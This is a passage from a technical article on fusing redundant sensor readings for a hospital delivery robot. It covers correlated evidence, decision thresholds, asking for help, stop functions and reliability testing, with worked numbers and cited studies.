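Adding a copy of an existing reading does not change the result of a cautious rule, so three identical outputs count as one. The simplest cautious rule compares outputs that may share an origin and keeps the lowest support any of them gives each explanation. If the three camera outputs favour a bag by 9 to 1, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, it keeps 4 to 1. Thierry Denœux's cautious rule for Dempster-Shafer evidence keeps the lowest weight, but its weights get smaller as the evidence gets stronger, so it would keep the strongest of the three outputs.

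| Rule | Every output counts | One output per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | bag | tie |
| Person if any output reports one | person | person |
| Product | 2% person | 57% person |
| Average | 34% person | 51% person |
| Dempster's rule | 1% to 2% person | 55% to 60% person |
| Minimum within each sensor, then product | 57% person | 57% person |

In this case, the choice between product, average and Dempster's rule matters much less than how often the front camera counts.

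An enlarged section may reveal something that the full picture does not, so counting the two as one report is not exactly right either. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much such partly dependent reports are worth. In their model, a source is right with a certain probability, and each of its reports copies the source with occasional errors. When single reports are right 65% of the time, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports at an error correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at 1.

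The same model with camera outputs that are right 90% of the time gives the following results for the heap:

| Correlation between the camera outputs' errors | Combined ratio for a bag | Probability of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 to 1 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 25 to 1 | 32% |
| 0.6 | 14 to 1 | 47% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 57% |

Counting correlated readings as one is exact only when their correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.6, it overstates the chance that a person is present by 10 percentage points, while counting each reading separately understates it by 45 points.

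A robot that has a language model write its summary could instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on 2,976 small problems, telling the models exactly how dependent the reports were on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered almost perfectly without the instruction. When the reports were independent, adding it pushed their answers off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount, so the instruction helped it when the reports were copies and harmed it when they were independent. A robot doesn't know how dependent its readings are, so its designers would have to test the instruction on labelled scenes.

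Positions need similar care. If the colour and thermal cameras each locate the heap with an error of 10 cm, combining them as independent gives 7 cm. If both errors come from the same bent mast, the error is still 10 cm. Covariance intersection allows for unknown dependence:

1 ÷ combined variance = w ÷ first variance + (1 − w) ÷ second variance,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. For two errors of 10 cm, it gives 10 cm. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) explains that the method amounts to a weighted geometric average of the two bell curves and aims never to understate the combined error. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that independence routinely fails when several robots or sensors pool what they know. An error estimate that is too small also makes the gate too narrow, so the software starts rejecting genuine matches.

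### Recording where the evidence came from

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* that software can't determine from the numbers alone whether outputs share an origin. Two outputs of "bag, 9 to 1" might come from one image that the robot processed twice, or from two cameras on opposite walls. The numbers are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only them must return the same result. Confidence and quality scores don't help, because they can be identical too.

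Their system, PACT, therefore requires a record of each output's origin, such as the image it came from. It links outputs that share an origin and puts all linked outputs in one group, including those linked only through a third. Within a group, it keeps the minimum amount of evidence for each explanation, and it then adds up the groups:

evidence for an explanation = sum over groups of (lowest evidence for it within the group).

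A lone output must keep its full evidence, and adding an output to a group must never increase the group's evidence. Among the rules that meet both requirements, taking the minimum keeps the most evidence.

To get probabilities, PACT adds one unit to each explanation's evidence and divides by the total. A camera output of 9 to 1 corresponds to 8 units for "bag" and none for "person", and the thermal reading corresponds to 11 units for "person". With grouping, the totals including the added units are 9 for "bag" and 12 for "person", so the chance of a person is again 57%. If each camera output were its own group, "bag" would have 25 units and the chance of a person would be 32%. Double counting therefore still distorts the result when evidence is added, though less than when it is multiplied.

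The rule can discard useful evidence. If two camera outputs indicate a bag and the enlarged section shows a hand, the minimum is zero for both explanations, so the robot ignores the hand as well as the two votes for a bag. A missing output also counts as zero, so one crashed program can cause the robot to disregard everything from that camera.

Jin and colleagues tested PACT on recordings of robots handling objects, using five cameras and giving a vision-language model four prompts for each image. The system had to decide whether the robot could go ahead with an action. Duplicating every output up to eight times changed none of the 720 responses for either of two models, as the mathematics guarantees.

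With the larger model, PACT approved 47 of 57 sound candidates, counting every output separately approved 48, and using one output per camera approved 45. None of the three methods approved a wrong candidate. With the smaller model, the numbers were 43, 42 and 44, in the same order. Grouping therefore kept copies from affecting the decisions but did not clearly improve them. Approval depended on whether the combined probability had risen between two moments and required no minimum amount of evidence, so inflated evidence was less likely to do harm. PACT also rejected all ten episodes of one task involving a hotel towel.

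A simulation of robots handing over objects shows how double counting could cause harm. In 2,400 constructed cases, three outputs confidently agreed on a wrong action, but two of them shared an origin and so belonged to the same group. PACT asked for confirmation every time, but without its check on the number of groups it would have approved all 2,400 actions. However, the check required three groups and the setup had only two, so PACT would also have asked for confirmation of correct actions with the same confident agreement.

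The records can be wrong. In the simulation, when half the records wrongly split a group, 4.9% of all decisions were wrong approvals, compared with 1.1% when the records wrongly merged groups. That favours merging in doubtful cases, but merging too much can reduce accuracy. In a test on handwritten digits, merging all six sets of image features lowered one model's accuracy by 63 percentage points.

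Jin and colleagues stress that separate groups of readings are not necessarily independent. The delivery robot's colour and thermal images come from different cameras, but those cameras share a mast and a clock. The study used recordings and compared decisions with reference actions, so it does not show whether people near a moving robot would be safer.

### What the summary should contain

The robot's original summary listed only a laundry bag. A more useful entry would keep the disagreement:

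| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | heap, 1.7 m long, stationary, left side of the corridor |
| Explanations | person 57%, laundry bag 43% |
| Evidence for a bag | front camera, 9 to 1, one image, 0.1 seconds old |
| Evidence for a person | thermal camera, 12 to 1, 0.2 seconds old |
| No preference | lidar |
| What would settle it | ten seconds of radar while standing still, or a view of the far side |

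When the readings support two explanations of an object, the summary lists both under a single object record. If the favoured label changes, the robot still keeps the object's earlier positions, whereas Uber's software in Tempe did not keep them.

Listing the sources lets the robot correct its estimate. If it discovers that the thermal camera has slipped, it can remove the factor of 12, and the chance of a person falls to 10%. With only the figure of 57%, it would have to start again. The list also prevents the robot from counting the same evidence twice, an error engineers call data incest. Suppose the robot sends its summary to a hospital server, which sends it back as a starting estimate. If the robot then adds the same camera image again, the odds change from 12 ÷ 9 to 12 ÷ 81, and the chance of a person drops to 13%.

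The age of a reading matters because the scene changes. Suppose the robot meets a person once every three minutes on average, and people enter a spot it has just found empty at the same rate. There would then be a 15% chance that someone is there 30 seconds later. The summary should therefore give a "no person" reading less weight as it gets older, and it should show a channel that has sent nothing as "unknown" instead of "clear".

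The planner can use the last item to choose the robot's next action. If the entry lists radar as the missing evidence, the planner can calculate whether a radar reading is worth standing still for ten seconds.

### Acting on an unclear object

The robot should treat an object as a person when the expected cost of ignoring a person exceeds that of a false alarm:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

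where p is the probability of a person. The threshold is therefore

p = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

With the earlier penalties of 1,000 seconds for a miss and 60 for a needless call, the threshold for calling is 60 ÷ 1,060, or 5.7%. At 57%, the robot should clearly call. Counting the front camera three times lowers the estimate to 2%, and that error alone would make the robot drive on without getting help for the person.

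Different actions need different thresholds. Slowing down and keeping a wide distance might add only 5 seconds, which would put the threshold at 0.5%. The robot would give the heap plenty of room even at 2%.

A low threshold leads to more needless stops and calls. Take 300 heaps on the floor at night, 200 of them bags and 100 of them people. The camera software again mislabels 10% of each, and the thermal camera detects warmth at the rates given above. If the two sensors err independently, the results are:

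| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Needless calls for 200 bags | People missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 seconds | 5.7% | 29 | 4 |
| 10,000 seconds | 0.6% | 200 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5.7% finds six more people but causes nine needless calls. At 0.6%, no combination of readings brings the probability below the threshold, so the robot calls a nurse to every heap and its two cameras no longer affect the decision. The estimate of four missed people is also optimistic, because the robot could miss up to ten if the same thick blankets keep both sensors from detecting a person.

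Jin and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their simulation. They penalized a wrong approval ten times as heavily as holding back, an illustrative ratio. On a scale where a robot that never acts gets a penalty of 1, one that always acts got 6.3 and their system got 0.87. Their system therefore did only a little better than never acting, though the test conditions were deliberately difficult.

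The number of needless calls also depends on how common bags are. During the day, before staff clear the laundry, there might be 20 bags for every person on the floor. At the 5.7% threshold, the robot would still find 96 of 100 people, but it would make 290 needless calls instead of 29.

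## What the robot does when its sensors disagree or are unsure

A robot that calls a nurse whenever the chance of a person exceeds 5.7% makes 290 needless calls during the day for every 100 people on the floor. It can avoid many of them by first trying something less disruptive, such as slowing down or taking another look. To do this, its software has to detect, while there is still time to act, that its summary of the situation may be wrong.

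### Signs that a reading may be wrong

Disagreement between channels is the easiest sign of a misread scene to check. If one channel reports a person and another reports none, one of them must be wrong. But if both miss the same person, they agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If each channel misses 1 person in 100 and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, then in 10,000 encounters with a person, exactly one channel misses the person 79 times and both do 60 times. Comparing the channels exposes only 57% of the encounters in which at least one fails. If the misses were independent, the comparison would expose more than 99%.

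The software can also check for sensor readings that imply something impossible. A robot travelling at 1 m/s can't move half a metre in a tenth of a second, and a laundry bag can't cross a corridor by itself. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a fault that such a check could catch. Strong light or infrared interference degrades a wheeled robot's depth camera, and the position-estimating software can then give a false reading of movement while the robot is still. Wheel sensors that measured no rotation would contradict that reading.

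Sensor self-tests check for faults in the device, such as a frozen image or a covered lens. A robot can also test a sensor against something whose position it already knows. For example, a depth camera pointed ahead and down should always measure the floor, so a gap there means either a hole or a failing sensor.

The person under the blanket may trigger none of these checks. The heap lies still, every sensor works, and if the blanket is thick enough, the thermal camera gives no reason to doubt the label "bag".

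### Learning where a sensor fails

An image can contain clues that the software is about to misread it. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, trained a neural network to predict where a stereo camera would fail. They drove a small wheeled robot carrying a stereo camera and a Kinect depth sensor for more than 1.4 km, indoors and outdoors. For points on the floor ahead, their software checked whether each sensor detected an obstacle. It treated the Kinect's readings as correct and labelled the matching patch of the camera image as a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm or correctly identified free floor. This produced about 6 million labelled patches without hand labelling.

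After training, the robot no longer needs the Kinect, and other robots can use the same network. To estimate its uncertainty, the network processes each patch 20 times with different parts of the network switched off at random. If the results vary widely, the prediction is unreliable. When Rabiee and Biswas dropped the least certain 30% of the data, accuracy rose from about 90% to more than 96%. The most common causes of failure were glare and the dark edges at the bottom of walls.

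The Kinect's own errors limit what the network can learn. If both sensors miss a clean glass door, the training data mark the stereo camera as correct. The designers of the delivery robot could use radar in the same way to learn which heaps the camera mislabels, but the robot would have to stand still for ten seconds at each heap, and few of the heaps would be people.

*Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) covers failures that are easier to detect, because the sensor returns no distance at all. In a corridor, a time-of-flight sensor left gaps on the floor and on glass. The system filled them with a neural network's distance estimates and added these to the lidar data. This raised the number of map cells marked as occupied by 55%, from 2,295 to 3,546, and the map flickered slightly less from frame to frame. The estimates worked less well as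 a replacement for the lidar. It is also unclear whether the map became more accurate, because the reference used for comparison was itself incomplete. Some of the extra cells marked chairs behind a glass wall, though the robot would reach the glass first.

Reacting to uncertainty does not protect a robot from errors it makes with high confidence. In *CovNav* (2026), a robot searches for objects in simulated buildings and reasons for longer when its quick answer is uncertain. Perception errors caused 45% to 52% of its failed runs. Another 19% to 21% came from faulty inferences, including cases where the quick mode was confidently wrong and so did not trigger the longer reasoning.

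### Matching the response to the doubt

Once the software has detected a doubt, the robot can respond in several ways. The table uses the thresholds from the previous section.

| Response | What triggers it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A sensor's reliable range shrinks, or a label is uncertain | A few seconds |
| Keep more distance | The chance that a heap is a person exceeds 0.5% | A few seconds, and space on the other side of the corridor |
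| Look again | A new view or a radar reading could change the decision | 4 to 10 seconds |
| Ask a person | The chance of a person still exceeds 5.7% after any worthwhile looks | About a minute of a nurse's time |
| Hand over | A needed channel has failed, or the robot can find no safe way on | A late delivery and a member of staff's attention |
| Stop | Anything is about to come within the stopping distance | A possible blockage |

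The robot often needs several of these responses at once. It might slow down and move towards the far wall while it looks again, and it must be able to stop at any point.

A robot that asks a person for help needs one fact and then continues by itself, while after a handover the person decides where it goes. Neither is suitable in an emergency, because a person may respond too late. In the Tempe crash, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The delivery robot should reach a safe position before handing over.

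*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives similar rules for a self-driving car. If fog shortens the range of its lidar, the car cuts its top speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. If the main software has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the car brakes hard. If the missed obstacle poses no risk of collision, the main software receives a report and the car drives on. If the air becomes too thick for the lidar to work reliably at any reasonable speed, the car abandons its trip and pulls over.

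Their speed rule also works in a corridor:

highest safe speed = −aL + √(a²L² + 2aD).

Here a is the braking rate, L the reaction time and D the distance available for stopping. Suppose the delivery robot brakes at 1 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and keeps a margin of 0.1 m. If dirt on the cover cuts the reliable range of its obstacle sensor to 0.4 m, D is 0.3 m and the robot may drive no faster than 0.6 m/s.

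Commercial robots have begun to use graded responses too. Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, can avoid people, stop or lower itself into a seated position (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The company's technology chief told Ars Technica that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. A robot that chooses its response this way can choose the wrong one if it misreads the scene.

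### Asking for help at a set error rate

A robot that asks about everything is a nuisance, and one that never asks will sometimes act on a bad guess. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, let the user choose the error rate and derive from it when the robot should ask. Their method, KnowNo, works like this:

1. A language model receives a description of the scene and the user's instruction, and suggests four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
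2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Conformal prediction removes the options that are too unlikely at the chosen error rate.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

For example, a user might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The robot can't rule out either one, so it asks which the user means. In the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. Princeton Engineering (2024) notes that a user would set a much lower error tolerance for a surgical robot than for one that tidies a living room.

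If each decision had a 1% chance of error, a trip with 20 independent decisions would include at least one error about 18% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences of decisions, so that the chosen error rate applies to the complete task. They score each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step.

For the heap, the robot asks for help if the setting leaves both "bag" and "person" in the set, but drives on if a looser setting leaves only "bag". Like the earlier guarantee for labels, this one is only an average over all scenes. It also assumes that the person who helps always answers correctly, and a nurse checking a phone may well reply "laundry" to a dark picture of a blanket. The robot should also send the thermal reading or ask the nurse to come and look. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and wanted 99%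 confidence. Under those conditions, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is about 1.2%, far above the corridor's error budget.

*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) applied the same idea to recognising rooms for robots that assist people with disabilities. The software had to match a description to the right room among pictures taken from above, and it asked for help when more than one room remained possible. The test covered 1,504 rooms.

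| Method | Rooms for which the robot asked | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | about 12% |
| Model lists the possible rooms itself | 15% | about 19% |
| Conformal prediction | 15% | 31% |
| Model states whether it is certain | 100% | 100% |

With the same amount of help, conformal prediction succeeded much more often than the model's own list. Its 31% success rate is still poor, and reaching a high rate would take many more questions. The descriptions also came from a model rather than people, so the calibration may not hold for the way a patient would describe a room.

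Researchers also need a way to weigh correct help against the number of questions. *PACT* (2026), which is unrelated to the system of the same name by Jin and colleagues, proposes

clarification utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step).

A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks in one step out of five scores 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75. One that never asks and is right 80% of the time scores 0.80, although it makes twice as many mistakes. This scoring may suit a robot that fetches tools. In the corridor, leaving a person on the floor is far worse than bothering a nurse, so the robot that asks would be the better choice despite its lower score.

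### Stopping for anything in the path

The responses described so far depend partly on how the software classifies an object. Many object detectors detect and classify an object in a single step, so uncertainty about the label can make them miss the object. In an earlier survey of fatal collisions involving automated driving, Bansal and colleagues found that in every case investigators had established or suspected a failure to detect an obstacle.

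They therefore divide the car's software into two layers. The main layer, Baidu's Apollo 5.0, does the driving and relies on neural networks. The safety layer groups lidar points into obstacles by simple geometry, ignores what the obstacles are, and can override the main layer to brake. Because the method is so simple, engineers can calculate in advance what it will detect. With the lidar in their simulation, it always detects an obstacle if

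height ≥ 0.037 × distance − 0.034,

with both in metres. It is certain to detect the back of a car, 0.75 m high, from 21 m away, and would detect a body 25 cm high from 7.7 m. The guarantee holds only if the obstacle is wide enough and the laser light returns from the first surface it meets, which excludes clean glass. It also does not cover the area close to the car, where the beams pass above low objects. In one example this gap is 6.7 m long, and the car needs additional low sensors to close it. The delivery robot likewise needs a sensor near the floor.

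In the simulation, the car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from distances of 10 to 100 m. Bansal and colleagues made the fault handler act as if the main layer had missed the vehicle. Up to the calculated safe speed of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), the results matched those of a car that braked from the start, so faster detection could not have prevented more collisions. The safety layer took an average of 7 milliseconds to find obstacles, compared with 69 for the equivalent step in the main layer. But both layers ran on the same computer, so the test does not show that the safety layer would keep working if the main layer's software crashed.

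Copying this design exactly would not fully protect against a misread scene in the corridor. The safety layer brakes only when the main layer has missed an obstacle. Otherwise it leaves the decision to the planner, even if the car is about to hit the obstacle, because a swerve might cause something worse. The delivery robot's main software has detected the heap and labelled it a bag, so if the robot's rules allow it to nudge bags aside, this kind of safety layer would let it push the heap. At walking pace a stop rarely causes anything worse, so the robot can use a stricter rule and stop for any object in its path, whether or not the summary lists it.

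A stop function is less dependable if it first has to recognise people. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) mounted a Kinect 3.45 m above a small robot arm. A neural network finds people's heads, and the software measures each person's distance from the arm. The arm runs at full speed if everyone is more than 1.55 m away, slows to half speed if someone is closer, and stops if anyone comes within 0.8 m. The researchers compared the results with 900 hand-labelled video frames.

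| Zone | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 85.6% | 97.7% | 57.4% |
| Half speed | 91.9% | 99.4% | 81.9% |
| Stop | 97.9% | 99.5% | 91.5% |

When the system placed someone in a zone, it was almost always right. But of the people who were in the stop zone, it failed to place 8.5% there, which is easy to overlook given the accuracy of 97.9%. Most misses in the full-speed zone were people the system didn't detect at all, probably because the Kinect provides no depth at the edges of its image. A tracker fills in some gaps between frames. The network detects heads from above, so it could miss the person under the blanket even in the middle of the image.

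A stop layer that ignores labels has the opposite weakness. If a draught blows a bed curtain into the corridor, the robot stops as it would for a person and may wait until somebody moves the curtain. At the heap, the robot stops in time, but nothing in this layer prompts it to call anyone. Designers can connect the two tasks by requiring the robot, whenever it stops for something long and low, to rule out a person using its other channels before it drives on.

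### How long the robot has to decide

The robot can use the time before it has to brake to resolve its doubt. To calculate that time, designers start with the separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to react. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues use a formula for robot arms that also fits the delivery robot once a margin is added:

separation = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's speed × braking time ÷ 2 + margin.

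The delivery robot drives at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², so braking takes 1 second. With a margin of 0.1 m, it needs

0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 m

for the person on the floor. For somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the standard ISO 13855 assumes, it needs

1.6 × 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.72 m.

The time left is the remaining distance divided by the speed at which the two approach each other. If the robot first detects both people at 6 m, it has (6 − 0.8) ÷ 1 = 5.2 seconds for the person on the floor and (6 − 2.72) ÷ 2.6 = 1.3 seconds for the one who is walking. A slower approach gives it more time:

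| Robot's speed | Separation, person on the floor | Time to decide | Separation, person walking | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 5.2 s | 2.72 m | 1.3 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.33 m | 11 s | 1.45 m | 2.2 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.21 m | 19 s | 1.01 m | 2.6 s |

Slowing down helps much more with the person on the floor than with the walking person, who keeps closing the gap even as the robot slows. But the walking person is easier to recognise and can step aside.

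The camera takes 52 images in 5.2 seconds, but together they may provide little more information than a single image. The sideways step takes 4 seconds, so it just fits in that time. The radar measurement takes ten seconds, which is too long, and a nurse's reply would probably take even longer. The robot therefore has to stop before it takes the measurement or waits for a reply, preferably a few metres away so that it does not crowd the person.

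All these times are shorter if the robot detects the person late. If the dark blanket is visible only from 2 m, 1.2 seconds remain. If a nurse steps out of a doorway 2 m ahead and walks towards the robot without looking up, the robot can stop in time from 0.5 m/s but not from 1 m/s. Designers can therefore have the robot slow down before every open door.

### When stopping is not safe

A robot that stops in the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide leaves 0.9 m on each side, which may be just enough for a wheelchair user but not for a bed about 1 m wide. In a doorway, the robot may block the way out during a fire or keep a fire door from closing. It should therefore usually brake before contact and then, if the way is clear, move to a place where it blocks nobody. Engineers call this final state a minimum risk condition. A car might stop at the side of the road, and the delivery robot might stop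 along a wall away from doors. If the robot can't move by itself, staff should be able to release its brakes and push it.

A wheeled robot stays upright when it stops, but Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that a humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse, possibly onto somebody. Engineers therefore choose an alternative to the category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, an earlier version of Digit uses a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. A category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards as well, and the arm in the experiment by Amaya-Mejía and colleagues uses this to resume work when the person leaves. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics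 CEO* (2026) reports that standards bodies are still developing safety standards specifically for humanoids, while Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship more than 50,000 of these robots in 2026.

Even a controlled stop can hurt someone nearby if the robot swings its arms into a neutral pose. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict whether a humanoid can stop safely from its current posture and position. In simulation, they replayed moments from the robot's work, triggered a stop at each, and recorded whether it fell or hit something. This monitor can then stop the robot before it enters a state from which stopping is dangerous. On five new runs with a real robot, it identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. In simulations of unfamiliar floors with higher friction, where a sudden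 stop can trip the robot, it identified only 74.7% of the unsafe states.

The monitor reached a detection rate above 99% in simulation, and Sun and colleagues argue that such a rate satisfies safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which is comparable to performance level d. But the 99% threshold suits a safety function that a machine needs less than about once a year. This robot entered risky states whenever it picked up or put down an object, and for a safety function needed that often, the standards instead limit dangerous failures per hour.

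The simulations also show what extra caution costs:

| Setting | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Cautious | 0.6% | 38% |

The cautious setting misses a tenth as many unsafe states but raises six times as many false alarms. On paper this is a good trade when a fall is much worse than an interruption. In a hospital, it may fail because of how people react. If the delivery robot stops at every curtain, sooner or later someone will tape over a sensor or switch the function off. Suppose a cautious stop layer misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, but staff leave it off for a tenth of the time. Its real miss rate is then

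0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101,

ten times as high as that of a less cautious layer that misses 1 in 100 and always stays on.

A robot that slows earlier makes fewer full stops, because it can often resolve a doubt before it reaches the separation distance. Staff also need a legitimate way to get a stuck robot moving, such as a button that lets it creep past an obstacle at 0.3 m/s while someone watches. The robot can log where people press the button. If they press it at the same bed every day, the hospital can tie back the curtain there instead of turning off the stop function.

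## Testing whether the redundancy works

Before a hospital lets the delivery robot drive alone at night, someone has to check that its extra channels help. The tests should measure how often each channel is wrong and how often several are wrong together, and check whether the situation summary and the robot's actions stay correct when one channel fails.

Developers more often report a detector's average accuracy, commonly as mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall for each class of object and averages the results over the classes. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that mAP gives little information about where a detector fails. If 1 in 200 people in the test images is covered, a detector can miss every covered person and lose only half a percentage point of recall.

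Average accuracy doesn't reveal shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in 0.5% of cases, but the overlap could reach 5% without any change in either model's accuracy. Detection accuracy also doesn't measure what happens after detection, where the errors in the Tempe collision arose.

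### Estimating error rates without a reference

To count the people a robot fails to detect, testers normally need somebody to mark everyone who appears in each recording. Redundant channels can replace part of this work, because disagreements between them reveal some of the errors.

Suppose the robot has three channels and, for now, no false alarms. Its recordings contain 10,000 unlabelled encounters with people, and each channel misses 100 of these people. The table compares independent misses with a case in which all three channels miss the same 60 people, who are lying under thick blankets.

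| What the channels report | Independent misses | 60 people hidden from all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three report a person | 9,703 | 9,820 |
| Two report a person | 294 | 119 |
| One reports a person | 3 | 0.5 |
| None reports a person | 0.01 | 60 |

If the misses are independent, the testers find about 100 encounters in which a given channel detects nobody while another detects a person. They correctly estimate the first channel's miss rate at 1%.

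With the blankets, they find only 40 such encounters for each channel, because the other 60 look exactly like an empty corridor. They estimate a miss rate of 40 ÷ 9,940, or 0.4%. If they also assume independence, they calculate that all three channels miss the same person in

0.004³ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁸

of encounters, which almost meets the corridor's budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The true rate is 60 in 10,000, more than 90,000 times as high. The robot with the dangerous shared error even looks better in the log, with about 120 disagreements instead of 297.

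*ALIVE* (2026) proves that the rate at which a source disagrees with the majority can differ from its true error rate by as much as the majority's own error rate. In the blanket example, that is 0.6 percentage points, the part the testers overlooked. Shared errors on this scale do occur. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents triaged 82,332 cases and were both wrong in 13.4% of them, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The agents had agreed in 57% of the cases that the combined system got wrong.

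Real channels also raise false alarms, so when only one channel reports a person, that report may be wrong. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on validating the perception of automated cars, address this with a statistical model in which it is unknown whether a limited area contains an object. They then estimate the detection and false alarm rates that best explain how often each combination of sensor reports occurs.

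Three sensors that each report whether an object is present can produce 2³ = 8 combinations of reports. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so only seven are independent. If the sensors' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: how often an object is present, three detection rates and three false alarm rates. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) describes an efficient way to solve such problems. With three sensors, however, no information is left over to measure how the errors depend on each other. Five sensors provide 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which leaves some information for measuring this dependence.

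Engineers still have to choose a model of the dependence. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) show with synthetic data that the method finds the right error rates if that model is adequate. They say the main challenge is checking the model without a reference truth.

Tests on real data gave mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the estimates for five car sensors with a reference made from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) obtained close estimates from Waymo's driving data, but they were not robust to changes in the method's settings.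 A hospital could use such estimates to notice that one channel is getting worse. To find people missed by every channel, the hospital also needs human reviewers to check a random sample of scenes in which no channel detects anyone.

### Deciding how long to test

In an earlier paper, the same group worked out how many hours of driving a safety target requires. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, use a target of 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant perception errors per hour as an example. They start from a prior that assumes almost nothing about the sensor and update it with the test result:

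estimated error rate = (0.5 + errors observed) ÷ hours driven.

If no errors occur, engineers can be 95% sure of meeting the target after

1.92 ÷ target rate = 19.2 million hours.

A single error in that time raises the 95% limit to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the sensor fails the test. The engineers must set the length of the test before it starts, because deciding when to stop based on the errors so far would bias the result.

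The paper argues that engineers easily misread the usual alternative, significance testing at the 5% level. Suppose only 20% of the systems that companies test are safe enough, half of those pass, and 5% of the unsafe ones pass too. Then

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 29%

of the systems that pass are unsafe, far more than the 5% might suggest.

The test hours also have to match the conditions of use. Berk and colleagues divide them by weather, with 65% in sunshine and 5% in snow, for example. The hospital would divide them by lighting and how busy the corridor is. Testers should also count a run of consecutive errors as one event, so if the robot labels the person under the blanket "bag" in 50 successive frames, they would record one miss.

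For three identical sensors with a majority vote, the 2017 paper calculates how long engineers must test each sensor without an error to show that the group meets the target:

| Error correlation | Hours for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

The 40-hour figure is also based on each error lasting one measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds. If errors lasted five seconds, like the robot's approach to the blanket, two sensors would be wrong at the same time more often, and each would need about 390 hours.

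In the 2018 paper, Berk and colleagues assume a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure for catastrophic accidents in civil aviation. Three independent sensors would each need roughly 1,000 hours of testing, compared with 2 billion for the whole system. Berk and colleagues argue that errors in cameras, radar and lidar should be only weakly dependent because the sensors work on different physical principles, but they leave measuring this dependence to future research.

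### Injecting faults

Some faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them on purpose, which they call fault injection. For the delivery robot, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a fault, its severity and its duration, for example thermal images that arrive 0.8 seconds late for ten seconds. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* provides ready-made faults for cameras, lidar and radar.
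2. Run the scene with the injection software switched on but no fault, as a control.
3. Apply the fault to one channel and leave the others unchanged.
4. Apply faults to two channels at once, beginning with channels that share a mast, a clock or a power supply.
5. Record every channel's reading, the situation summary and the robot's action.
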